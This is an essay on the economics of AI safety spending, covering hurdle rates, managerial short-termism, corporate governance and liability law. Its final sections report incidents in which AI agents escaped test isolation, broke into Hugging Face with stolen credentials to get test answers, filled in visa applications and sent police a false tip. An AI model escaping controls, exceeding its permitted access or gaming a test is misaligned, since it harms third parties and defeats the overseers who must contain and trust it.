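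Gormsen and Huber collected hurdle rates from listed companies' conference calls with investors rather than from questionnaires. Managers sometimes mention the rates on these calls, and they have a reason to be accurate, since lawyers can quote the calls in securities lawsuits. Research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls held between 2002 and 2021. On one call, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at "about 9 or 9.5 percent" and its hurdle rate at 15%. The average hurdle rate across 1,284 companies was 15.7%, while companies' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4%.

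Much of that gap arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and raise the hurdle rate to cover them. In the 15% of cases where Gormsen and Huber were certain that the forecast included all such costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%. Wood (2026) reports in *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered* that the median gap among these companies was two points, and that at least a tenth had no gap. A 15% hurdle rate can therefore be a reasonable way to make a new shop help pay for headquarters, but it also charges a safety measure for head-office costs that the measure may not increase.

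Rates are similar outside the United States and among smaller companies. *Sticky hurdles* (Shah, Bunn and Melolinna, 2025) reports a mean hurdle rate of 16% and a median of 14% from a survey of 2,227 British firms in early 2024. But only about 30% of the firms, weighted by employment, set a hurdle rate. These surveys describe companies in general, and an AI developer might use a lower rate for safety work or decide without one.

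### Why rates exceed the cost of capital

One explanation for hurdle rates above the cost of capital is that companies are short of managers, since someone who is running one project cannot run another. Jagannathan, Matsa and their co-authors tested this against the idea that companies are short of funds. Companies that reported organisational limits set hurdle rates further above their cost of capital than others did. Companies with plenty of cash and little debt also had high hurdle rates, while those with trouble raising money had rates closer to their cost of capital, which is the opposite of what a shortage of funds would produce.

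Scarce staff also make it worthwhile to wait. Suppose a company has one team free and could start a project today with a net present value of $10 million. If there is an even chance that a $30 million project will turn up next year, keeping the team free is worth about $14 million at an 8% rate, so the company should decline today's project. A high hurdle rate is a crude way to keep staff free for better projects. In the 2011 working paper, the cost of equity explained 10% of the variation in hurdle rates, while measures of the value of waiting explained 35%. Fast-growing companies had higher hurdle rates than slow-growing ones despite having a lower cost of capital.

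The British evidence does not support this explanation well. Shah and colleagues found that, if anything, firms with more cash had lower hurdle rates, and they found no strong evidence for operational limits. Uncertainty mattered more. Firms that reported little uncertainty had hurdle rates nearly five percentage points lower than firms that reported a middling amount. Only 4% of the firms in their sample that used hurdle rates were listed on a stock exchange, whereas the American studies covered listed companies, so both findings could be right about different kinds of firm.

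Wood thinks that even healthy companies can invest only a limited amount in a given period, because shareholders dislike new share issues and dividend cuts, and too much debt is dangerous. A successful company that accepted every project with a return above its cost of capital would reach that limit, and a higher hurdle rate keeps its investment below it. Earlier tests could miss this because they looked for companies in financial distress. Wood's model is consistent with the main facts, but Wood could not test it on Gormsen and Huber's raw data because legal restrictions prevent other researchers from using them.

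Managers might also raise the hurdle rate because they know that people who propose projects exaggerate. Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, surveyed chief financial officers and found that they considered their plans reliable only about two years ahead. Research that Graham cites suggests that such executives' forecasts are right on average but too narrow, so very bad and very good results are both more common than they expect. With a high hurdle rate, a project that managers expect to return 15% can disappoint them and still earn more than the 8% cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber accept that optimism may play some part, but they can explain the level of rates without it. Hurdle rates that covered all costs averaged 11.5%, and American companies earned an average of 13.5% on invested capital. If forecasts had been badly inflated, actual returns would probably have fallen below the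 hurdle.

Raising the hurdle rate is also a poor way to correct for exaggerated forecasts. If a project's sponsor overstates every year's gains by the same percentage, the analyst should cut them all by a uniform percentage. Raising the rate from 8% to 15% would cut the present value of the first year's gains by 6% and the tenth year's by 47%. Some finance executives quoted by AFP prefer to adjust the forecasts instead, partly because this makes the reason for the adjustment visible.

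Habit explains some of the rest of the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber's (2025) summary of their research, reports that most companies revise their estimate of the cost of capital every year but change their hurdle rate less than once every five years. When the cost of capital moves by one percentage point, the hurdle rate hardly moves for the first two years and moves by about a quarter of a point after three or four. The packaging company Ball, an example in *Sticky Discount Rates*, kept a 9% hurdle rate while its cost of capital fell below 6%. As interest rates fell, the average gap in the United States grew from three points in 2002 to five in 2020.

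Slow adjustment explains why the gap grew but not why it was already wide in 1990. It can also narrow the gap. When British interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, hurdle rates were slow to follow, and even firms that relied on outside finance raised theirs by only about half as much.

Managers may also use a high hurdle rate to bargain. Rice Business' *How Do Firms Actually Use Hurdle Rates?* describes a company that is planning a factory and tells landowners and builders that the project will not go ahead unless they lower their prices. The company may lose some good projects this way but gets better terms on the rest.

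Scarce staff, the prospect of better projects later, limited funds and bargaining can each justify turning down an ordinary project that would return 10%. Wood argues that regulators who forced hurdle rates down could do serious economic damage. That warning seems fair if limits on finance are as common as Wood thinks. Habit is a weaker justification, since a rate that suited a company in 2002 can be wrong twenty years later.

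### Why the same rate misprices mitigation

A new product usually earns most when the economy is strong and customers have money. Mitigation is more like insurance. It is most valuable in bad times, when it prevents a disaster that would have ruined the company. A homeowner with a 1% yearly chance of losing a $1 million house might pay $12,000 a year for insurance that pays out $10,000 a year on average. The expected return is about −17%, but the policy is sensible because the money arrives when the homeowner most needs it. A homeowner who demanded a 15% return would pay no more than about $8,700, and no insurer would sell at that price.

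Unlike homeowners, shareholders can own many companies. If the disaster would ruin one developer without affecting the rest of the market, a shareholder with a broad portfolio doesn't need protection against it. The saving then has a β of 0, so its discount rate should be the riskless rate, 4% in the example above. If the disaster would depress the whole market, the saving arrives when all the shareholder's investments are doing badly. Its β is then negative, so the rate should be below 4%. Freeman and Groom's lower rate for public projects that protect society from severe shocks rests on the same logic. The company's ten savings of $32 million are worth about $260 million at 4% and about $287 million at 2%. The capital asset pricing model predicts actual share returns poorly, so these rates are not exact, but a premium for ordinary business risk is hard to justify in either case.

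However, the mitigation protects the owners' shares, whose value moves with the market, so the saving is riskier than a fixed insurance payment and the right discount rate may be nearer the company's cost of capital. But then the analyst should also let the stake grow. If the company pays no dividends and its shareholders expect 8% a year, the $40 billion stake should be worth about $86 billion in ten years, and the tenth year's saving would be $69 million instead of $32 million. Discounted at 8%, that $69 million is worth $32 million today. The growth and the discounting cancel out in every year, so the ten savings are worth $320 million, about twice what the company calculates with a fixed stake and a 15% rate.

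Companies have made this kind of error with savings that are much easier to value. Tax law lets a company deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profits over several years. The company knows the schedule, so the tax savings are almost certain, and in theory it should discount them at the after-tax riskless rate. Summers (1986), in *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances*, surveyed 200 major corporations and found that they typically discounted these savings at about 15%. At that rate, $100 of tax savings due in ten years is worth $25 today, compared with about $68 at 4%.

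The mistake comes from using one rate for every project, as most companies in Gormsen and Huber's data do. *The WACC Fallacy* (WACC stands for weighted average cost of capital) shows how much a project's value depends on the rate. A project that pays a dollar a year forever is worth $10 at 10% and $12.50 at 8%. Since 2016, some of the largest energy firms have applied lower rates to renewable energy than to the rest of their business. An AI developer could likewise apply a lower rate to safety projects.

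Few of the good reasons for a high rate apply to mitigation. If safety work would occupy scarce engineers, the analyst can add the profit they would have earned elsewhere to the cost of the work instead of raising the rate. Adding $60 million for their time would still leave the hypothetical mitigation with a net social value of about $2.95 billion. Waiting for a better opportunity is also more dangerous with a safeguard than with a factory, because the accident may happen in the meantime. Nor does a high rate help the company bargain when the main cost is a delay to its own product, since there is no supplier to bargain with.

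In the AFP survey, 48% of organisations said they raise the hurdle rate to reflect risk. Doing so lowers the estimated value of a factory with uncertain sales, which is at least an adjustment in the right direction. But if a company does the same for mitigation, a greater danger of disaster can lead it to put a lower value on preventing that disaster.

At a high hurdle rate, extra years of protection also add little value. If the invented mitigation worked for twenty years instead of ten, the present value of the company's savings at 3% would rise from $273 million to $476 million, enough to cover the $400 million cost. At 15% it would rise from $161 million to $200 million. Even if the mitigation worked forever, the savings at 15% would be worth only $213 million.

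### Harm in two years or in twenty

If a serious AI harm is likely to come soon, the discount rate matters much less. Suppose the $200 billion harm could happen only once, at a known date, and the mitigation would lower its probability by two percentage points. This would save society an expected $4 billion at that date. The company counts $320 million because of the 40% return probability and the $40 billion cap on what its owners can lose. The table shows what these amounts are worth today.

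| Whose losses count, and at what rate | Harm in 2 years | Harm in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, at 3% | $3.77 billion | $2.21 billion |
| Everyone's, at 15% | $3.02 billion | $244 million |
| The company's own, at 3% | $302 million | $177 million |
| The company's own, at 15% | $242 million | $20 million |

Counting only the company's own losses removes 92% of the value at either date. Discounting at 15% instead of 3% removes about a fifth of the value when the harm is two years away and about nine-tenths when it is twenty years away. For the nearer harm, making the company bear the whole loss would easily persuade it to spend $400 million, but lowering its hurdle rate would not. For the distant harm, the company would have to both bear the whole loss and use a lower rate.

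People who expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore have good reason to care more about liability than about hurdle rates. Jones's estimates of the risk cover only the next ten years, which also makes a high rate less damaging than it is for problems such as nuclear waste. But a company may pay long after the harm, as DuPont did. If the AI harm happened in two years and the company paid ten years later, its $320 million would be worth about $60 million today, discounted at 15%. Shareholders could still lose money sooner, because the share price would fall as soon as investors expected the company to pay.

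### Where the 15% rate changes the decision

In the invented company's accounts, ten yearly savings of $32 million are worth $161 million at 15%, so the mitigation's net present value is about −$239 million, compared with −$127 million at 3%. Part of that difference arises because only the 15% rate includes inflation. If the savings rose with prices at 2% a year, they would be worth about $175 million at 15%.

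The company would reject the mitigation even at a discount rate of zero, because the ten savings add up to $320 million, less than the $400 million cost. The hurdle rate only makes the shortfall larger.

With a $400 billion stake, the yearly saving would be $160 million. At a 15% hurdle rate, the ten yearly savings are worth about $803 million, twice the cost, so the mitigation passes. It would pass at any hurdle rate up to about 38%.

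At 3% the mitigation breaks even for a company with about $59 billion at stake, and at 15% for one with about $100 billion. Only companies between those two figures would approve it at the government's 3% rate but reject it at their own 15% rate. The largest AI developers are worth more than ten times the upper figure, so for a harm of this size a 15% hurdle rate would not stop them from approving the mitigation. It could still lead them to reject measures that cost more, reduce the risk less or take decades to pay off.

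## Managers' time horizons and pay

The hypothetical mitigation protects the company for ten years, but the executive who decides whether to pay for it may leave sooner, and many executives sell their shares when they can. An executive who expects to leave in four years has little personal reason to care about a loss in year seven.

The mitigation's cost is also more visible than its benefit. If the $400 million is profit lost through a four-week delay, it appears in that quarter's accounts, and the executive has to explain it to the board and investors. The benefit, a drop in the chance of the harm from about 1.6% to about 0.8% over four years, never appears in the accounts. In about 99 cases out of 100, an executive who paid for the mitigation would have the same safety record as one who refused, but would have earned the company $400 million less.

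Economists call this bias towards early results managerial myopia, or short-termism. Many have doubted that it can last in a company with publicly traded shares. A share is a claim on all future profits, so investors should pay less for a company that sacrifices later profits for early results. An executive who plans to sell her shares in four years would then still care about profits in the tenth year, because the buyer would. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that myopia is a problem only when managers care too little about the share price.

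### Stein's model

Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) showed that Jensen's argument can fail even if investors make no systematic mistakes. In the model, a company's yearly earnings have a lasting part, which drifts slowly up or down, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast later years. The manager can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for instance by turning down a good investment, and investors cannot see how much the manager does this.

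Let b be the earnings that the manager shifts into this year, and c(b) the earnings that the company gives up next year as a result. The company is worth most when b is zero. But the manager will sell a fraction π of their shares at the current price, and each extra dollar of earnings this year raises investors' forecast for every later year by α dollars. That adds α/r to the price, where r is the return that shareholders require. The manager keeps shifting earnings until

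c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

c′(b) is what the last dollar shifted costs next year. A manager who sells no shares has a π of zero and stops at 1 + r, which is best for the company. Suppose instead that r is 8%, the manager sells 5% of their shares each year, and α is 0.1. Then c′(b) is about 1.21, so the manager turns down any hidden investment that returns less than about 21%. This is one more possible reason for hurdle rates above the cost of capital.

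Investors in the model expect this behaviour and correct for it. If they think a company has shifted $10 million into this year, they subtract $10 million from its reported earnings. A company that earned $100 million and reported it honestly would look as if it had earned $90 million, so honest reporting would lower its share price. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody padded earnings, but each manager gains by doing it.

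The model applies only to spending that investors cannot identify. Stein expects managers to protect investments that are easy to see, such as a new factory. Extra staff time for clients is harder to see because the accounts record it as an ordinary operating cost. Much safety work is hard to see for the same reason. Two more months of testing raise costs and delay sales, and an outsider cannot easily distinguish them from two months of slow engineering.

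### Evidence from surveys and share options

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) describes a 2003 survey that asked American finance executives how they would react if their company seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Among technology companies, the figures were 90% and 72%. Only 8% of executives overall said they would change an accounting assumption. One executive explained that auditors can challenge accounting choices but not ordinary business decisions.

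The survey also described a project that would return 16% at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. When the company could take the project and still meet analysts' forecasts, executives put the chance of it doing so at 80% on average. When the project would make the company miss the forecast by ten cents a share, the average fell to 59%. A higher hurdle rate can explain why the first figure was below 100%, but not the drop, since the project's return was the same in both cases.

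The executives said they cared more about the share price and their own reputations than about bonuses. About 77% said that meeting targets helped the management team's external reputation, while only 40% said that it helped employees earn bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. Graham and colleagues note that the executives may have found it easier to admit to these motives than to wanting a bonus.

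Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and their answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would actually do. Most of the 20 executives interviewed also approved of giving up long-term value to meet a forecast only if the loss was not too large. Missing a forecast can hurt a company badly, so an executive might cut maintenance because that seems less harmful.

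A change in accounting rules made it possible to test how pay affects managers' real decisions. Companies often pay executives in share options that they can use only after a set period, when the options vest. A rule adopted in 2004 would have made companies report a cost for unvested options they had already granted. Hundreds of companies avoided this by letting executives use the options at once. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 of them. Early vesting cut chief executives' incentives from unvested shares and options by 78%, so far more of their wealth was now in options they could cash in immediately at the current share price.

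The rule took effect at different times for different companies because their financial years ended on different dates, and those dates have little to do with investment plans. This let Ladika and Sautner compare otherwise similar companies in the same year. Companies that released the options cut spending on equipment and research, by a combined $14 million at the median company. Soon afterwards they reported higher earnings and beat forecasts more often, and their share prices rose temporarily. Over the next year their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

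A typical rise in the share of options released cut the investment rate by 41% of its earlier average, according to a summary for the Frankfurt School, the German business school where Sautner worked. This is stronger evidence than the survey, though it doesn't show that every cancelled project was worth having. It also helps to settle the dispute between Jensen and Stein about share ownership. *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (2013) points out that theories of myopia depend on how much of an executive's pay is tied to the short-term price, rather than on the total amount of shares and options. An executive with large holdings can therefore have either a long or a short horizon.

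### Public and private companies

If pressure from the stock market makes managers short-sighted, companies without traded shares should invest differently. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) tested this in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, using records that accounting firms collected on their private American clients. They compared private companies with listed ones of similar size in the same industry, covering more than 400,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011. The private companies invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in opportunities.

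Private companies could differ from listed ones in many ways, so Asker and colleagues also tested a prediction of theories like Stein's, that the gap should be wider where share prices react strongly to earnings news (a high α). They found no gap where prices did not react, and a wider gap where prices reacted more strongly. Asker and Ljungqvist also report, in *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, that companies became less responsive after going public.

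Other studies, however, have found that public companies invest as much as private ones, or more. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, used US tax returns representing all American corporations. Public and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but public ones spent about 50% more on research and development relative to their assets. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It*, found that companies devoted more of their investment to research after listing and less after going private. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, examined 74,670 natural gas projects and found that private companies responded less to new opportunities. They sold new sites that were expensive to drill to public companies, which could raise money more easily.

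These results leave it unclear whether a stock market listing itself affects investment. In the tax data, public companies spend more on research, which is closer to what AI developers do than buying machines is. The evidence on vesting is more useful for judging safety spending because it tracks how investment changed when executives' own incentives changed.

### BP's refinery at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. BP had acquired the refinery through its merger with Amoco in 1999. Soon afterwards, BP's chief executive, John Browne, ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left the site "vulnerable to a catastrophe".

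Much of the refinery's equipment was already in disrepair when Browne ordered the cut, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. The cuts reduced the number of operators and the training budget, and in late 2004 executives asked for a further 25% cut for 2005. One old piece of equipment, a blowdown drum, released flammable liquid and vapour straight into the air. The spending cuts discouraged managers from replacing it with a flare system that could have prevented the accident, according to Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster*. BP's executives had also received audits from 2002 onwards describing serious safety problems.

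BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety, and EHS Today reported that BP's own inquiry had not named the cuts as a root cause. Maintenance spending at the refinery rose by 33% between 2002 and 2004, but the investigators attributed much of the increase to unplanned shutdowns and mechanical failures, the NZ Herald reported. A company has to pay to fix a broken pump at once, but it can go for years without replacing a drum that still works and see no loss.

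The case doesn't fit the simplest explanation based on short horizons, because Browne was still chief executive when the refinery exploded, six years after he ordered the cut. The explosion also harmed people working at BP's own site, whom the company had far more reason to protect than strangers. The accident doesn't show whether longer-term pay would have changed the decisions, but it does show how a company can save money on prevention for years before the danger becomes obvious.

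### The case against short-termism

Complaints about American short-termism date back to at least the 1980s. A 1985 study that Stein cites asked about 500 large American and Japanese companies to rank nine objectives. American executives ranked a higher share price second, and Japanese executives ranked it last. The study concluded that Japanese companies had a competitive advantage because they were free from pressure over their share price.

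If that advantage were large and lasting, it should be visible by now. *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism* (Roe, 2022) examined about fifty years of trends and found little sign of it. American companies have spent a falling share of their money on equipment, but such spending has fallen faster among European and Japanese companies, which depend less on stock markets. American corporate research spending has grown faster than the economy since the 1970s.

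Critics also point to the money that companies return to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. Roe replies that companies still hold near-record amounts of cash, largely because new borrowing has matched the payouts. The net amount that the large companies in the S&P 500 return each year is also close to the net new investment in smaller listed companies, so the money may be moving to businesses with more use for it.

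Roe concedes that research and investment might have grown even more without stock-market pressure. National totals are also weak evidence about prevention. A country's research spending could rise every year while its companies neglected maintenance, because both can cost money now but only research may lead to something to sell.

Roe makes a more important objection in *Missing the Target*, a 2022 book on short-termism. The book attributes some of the problems blamed on short horizons more to selfishness. The invented company illustrates this. Its owners count only 8 cents of each dollar of harm because of the return probability and the cap on their losses, and would do so even if they planned to hold their shares forever. A longer horizon would make the company more willing to wait for its own savings, but would not make it count other people's.

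### What long-term spending on AI shows

Investors in AI are evidently willing to pay for profits many years away. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, yet investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reports that Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to computing and that Google plans to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. These plans are also hard to explain if executives think only about the next quarter.

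A willingness to wait for profits does not necessarily extend to preventing losses. Investors can see that a data centre has been built and that customers are using it, so an executive who leaves after four years can sell shares at a price that reflects its future revenue. A mitigation that works gives investors nothing similar to observe, so they would have to trust the company's claim that it had cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.4% to 0.2%.

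Even if investors believed a mitigation would work, they would hardly notice its effect on the share price. Suppose a company worth $400 billion spends $400 million on a mitigation that saves it $160 million a year. At an 8% cost of capital, ten years of savings are worth about $1.07 billion, so the mitigation adds about $670 million after its cost. That is 0.17% of the company's value, too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements in the share price.

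A weak quarter is much easier to notice. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered slow for the company, and its estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. At a value of $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of $60 billion, or 150 times the cost of the hypothetical mitigation. An executive who saw this might hesitate to delay a launch by four weeks, although Mowshowitz thinks the fall was small because investors already expected a poor quarter.

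This pressure may grow as AI companies mature. In Stein's model, start-ups face less pressure over current earnings because investors can learn little from those earnings about an eventual product. An investor told Stein that analysts of technology start-ups don't worry about current earnings "until they turn positive". Anthropic reached that point in 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter.

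Founders may have longer horizons. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, which would make it hard for outside investors to remove them over a bad quarter. Founders may also care about the company's reputation for the rest of their lives. A four-year horizon fits a hired executive or the head of a product team better than it fits a founder.

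### Deferred pay, clawbacks and safety bonuses

The evidence on vesting suggests making executives wait longer for their shares. Deferred pay also makes them more likely to stay. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied 767 companies that had removed vesting periods because of the new accounting rule. Chief executives could then keep an extra $1.5 million in shares and options if they left, and their voluntary departure rate rose from 6% to 19%.

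A change of that size could reverse a decision about safety. Suppose the chief executive of the $400 billion company counts each year's saving only if still in the job that year. At a 15% discount rate and a 6% chance of leaving each year, the ten yearly savings are worth about $620 million to the executive, more than the mitigation's $400 million cost. At a 19% chance of leaving each year, they are worth about $370 million, and the executive rejects the mitigation.

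Longer vesting can also encourage short-termism when a company might replace its chief executive early, as Laux (2011) showed with a theoretical model in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*. Executives who would forfeit unvested options if fired after a bad year have more reason to make the current year look good. The fear of dismissal in Graham and colleagues' survey suggests that this is a real concern. A company could reduce the problem by letting departing executives keep their shares but not sell them for several years, though executives would then have less reason to stay.

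A clawback lets a company take back pay it has already handed over. It could reach an executive who left before the disaster, but can recover only what the executive received. Suppose an executive earns $20 million a year for four years, and the company can reclaim all $80 million if the disaster happens within the decade. The mitigation lowers the chance of disaster by about two percentage points, so it saves the executive about $1.6 million on average. If the four-week delay costs the executive a $2 million bonus this year, the executive is still better off financially refusing the mitigation. Individuals, like companies, can be judgment-proof, and $80 million is 0.04% of the harm.

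Safety bonuses are hard to design because safety is hard to measure. If a company paid an executive $1 million for every year without a catastrophe, the executive would collect it in 99.6% of years without the mitigation and 99.8% with it, so funding the mitigation would raise the expected bonus by $2,000 a year. A useful bonus therefore has to reward something that happens more often, such as completed tests or repaired weaknesses, but people can then meet the target without making anything safer. The investigators at Texas City described a "check-the-box mentality" in which staff completed paperwork, and found broken alarms and gauges that operators could not read.

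Deferred shares look like the best of these tools, because the evidence that vesting affects investment is fairly good. But shares tie executives to the value of the company, so even a perfect scheme would only make them care about what shareholders can lose.

### Public benefit status and Anthropic's trust

A company can instead change whom its directors answer to. Axios considers Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation more significant than the nonprofit foundation linked to OpenAI, and suggests that this status could lead some investors to discount the shares. A discount would make sense if they expected the company to give up profits for safety. It would also make raising money more expensive, so a company could be worse off just for making that commitment.

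The status allows directors to protect strangers at shareholders' expense but does not require them to, and the company still competes with others that have made no such promise. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-offering documents as saying that it will let outside evaluators into the company but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's board. Its members lose no money in a bad quarter and have no shares to sell. In principle, this removes both the short time horizon and the reason to ignore losses larger than the owners' stake. Directors they choose could count all $400 million of the yearly saving instead of $32 million.

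Anthropic's trust has less power than this suggests. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule it together, and it will run the company only after enough founders have left. Employees who own shares would also bear part of the cost of any delay. Some employees joined because they worry about AI, and the founders say they worry too, so both groups may often agree with the trust. Anthropic's caution is therefore likely to depend mainly on the views of its founders and employees. The trust could matter more after the founders leave, if its members know enough about AI risk to question the managers.

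### A four-year horizon in the invented company

The invented company's manager looks four years ahead and ignores the other six years of savings. At the 15% hurdle rate, four yearly savings of $32 million are worth

$32 million × (1/1.15 + 1/1.15² + 1/1.15³ + 1/1.15⁴) ≈ $91 million

The ten savings are worth $161 million to the company but only $91 million to the manager. The mitigation's net present value is negative for both, at about −$239 million for the company and about −$309 million for the manager, so the manager rejects a project that the company would have rejected anyway. The $91 million is less than 3% of the $3.41 billion that the same mitigation saves everyone combined.

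If the company's hurdle rate is high because its managers are short-sighted, as Stein's model implies, then applying a four-year limit on top of a 15% rate counts that short-sightedness twice and overstates the reduction. At an 8% rate, the four years of savings would be worth $106 million, which would not change the decision.

For the company with $400 billion at stake, savings of $160 million a year, discounted at 15%, are worth about $803 million over all ten years but about $457 million over the first four. A manager with a four-year horizon would narrowly approve the project, with a net present value of about $57 million, but one with a three-year horizon would value the savings at about $365 million and reject it.

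The four-year horizon raises the stake at which the mitigation breaks even at 15% from about $100 billion to about $175 billion. Only companies between those two values would change their decision if they gave the manager a ten-year horizon. Larger companies would approve the mitigation under either horizon, but under the four-year horizon their approval depends heavily on the 40% probability that the harm comes back to the company. If the manager put that probability below about 35%, even a company worth trillions of dollars would turn the project down.

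## Liability rules: making the harm come back to the company

How often a company pays for the harm it causes depends largely on tort law, which lets victims sue whoever harmed them. Legislators and judges can change what victims must prove, whom they can sue and how much they can collect.

### What victims must prove

Most American tort claims rest on negligence. The victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. Suppose a thief steals a model and uses it to make a virus. The victims would have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and show that it would have stopped the thief, even though the company would hold most of the evidence.

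Nobody knows yet what courts will treat as reasonable care in AI development. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on risk management at AI developers, argues that voluntary safety standards already carry legal force, because American courts ask which practices are reasonable, not just which are common. On that view, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its competitors were equally careless. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts a narrower inquiry, in which courts would ask whether the developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a model at all. Courts already take this approach to car accidents, where they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the driver should have bought a lighter car.

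The invented company's accounts depend heavily on which view is right. If courts clearly required the $400 million mitigation, a company that bought it would owe nothing even if the disaster still happened, while a company that skipped it would face the full 0.4% yearly chance. Buying the mitigation would then save the owners 0.4 × 0.4% × $40 billion, or $64 million a year, twice the $32 million in the earlier accounts. But if the mitigation were new and courts required only established practice, a company that followed that practice would owe nothing with or without the mitigation, so the threat of a negligence suit would give it no reason to buy it.

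Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. The victim has to prove the defect, not the maker's carelessness, although many American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to the negligence question. The idea of a defect also fits some AI harms badly, because a model that helps a terrorist may be following instructions exactly as its developer intended.

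Strict liability removes the question of fault. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. American courts apply the rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite, because a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI fits this description. Judges and juries would then not have to work out from the latest research what a reasonable developer would have done, though the victim would still have to prove that the activity caused the harm.

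Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this rule for risks of physical injury and property damage, so it may not cover stolen data or lost money. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts were unlikely to apply strict liability to AI makers under current law, at least if they saw AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security.

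Strict liability gives a higher return probability than negligence because victims do not have to prove carelessness. Suppose victims can trace the harm to the invented company and bring a case 80% of the time, and can prove carelessness in half of those cases. The return probability is then 40% under negligence and 80% under strict liability. Strict liability also makes a company count the risk that remains after it has taken every reasonable precaution, which gives it a reason to ask whether the activity is worth the danger.

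Neither rule helps victims who don't know whom to sue. In October 2026, Kahn reports, Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic seems to have found out only by searching its own logs, and it did not tell the governments involved until months after the events.

### The Hugging Face break-in

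In July 2026, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and that the models got past controls meant to isolate them. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), they entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software weakness. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test. They reached five customer datasets, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

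Hugging Face would have a plausible negligence claim, since OpenAI ran dangerous tests without noticing that the agents had escaped. Product liability fits poorly because the agents were part of an internal experiment, not a product someone had bought. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness, but its loss was digital, and Porcaro thinks the traditional rule is weakest for digital losses.

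California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under different laws. The complaint alleges unfair business practices and public nuisance (interference with rights that a whole community shares). Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models that it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it has published a technical report and an independent one.

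Bonta is asking for a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from them, repayment of money that others lost, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would come to $400,000, a negligible sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a misleading safety claim once for each of a million Californians, they would come to $5 billion. This wide range makes it hard for an analyst to choose a figure for future penalties.

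Four nonprofit groups sued four days before California did, and they are not asking for damages. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint uses the same California unfair competition law and cites company executives' warnings of catastrophe.

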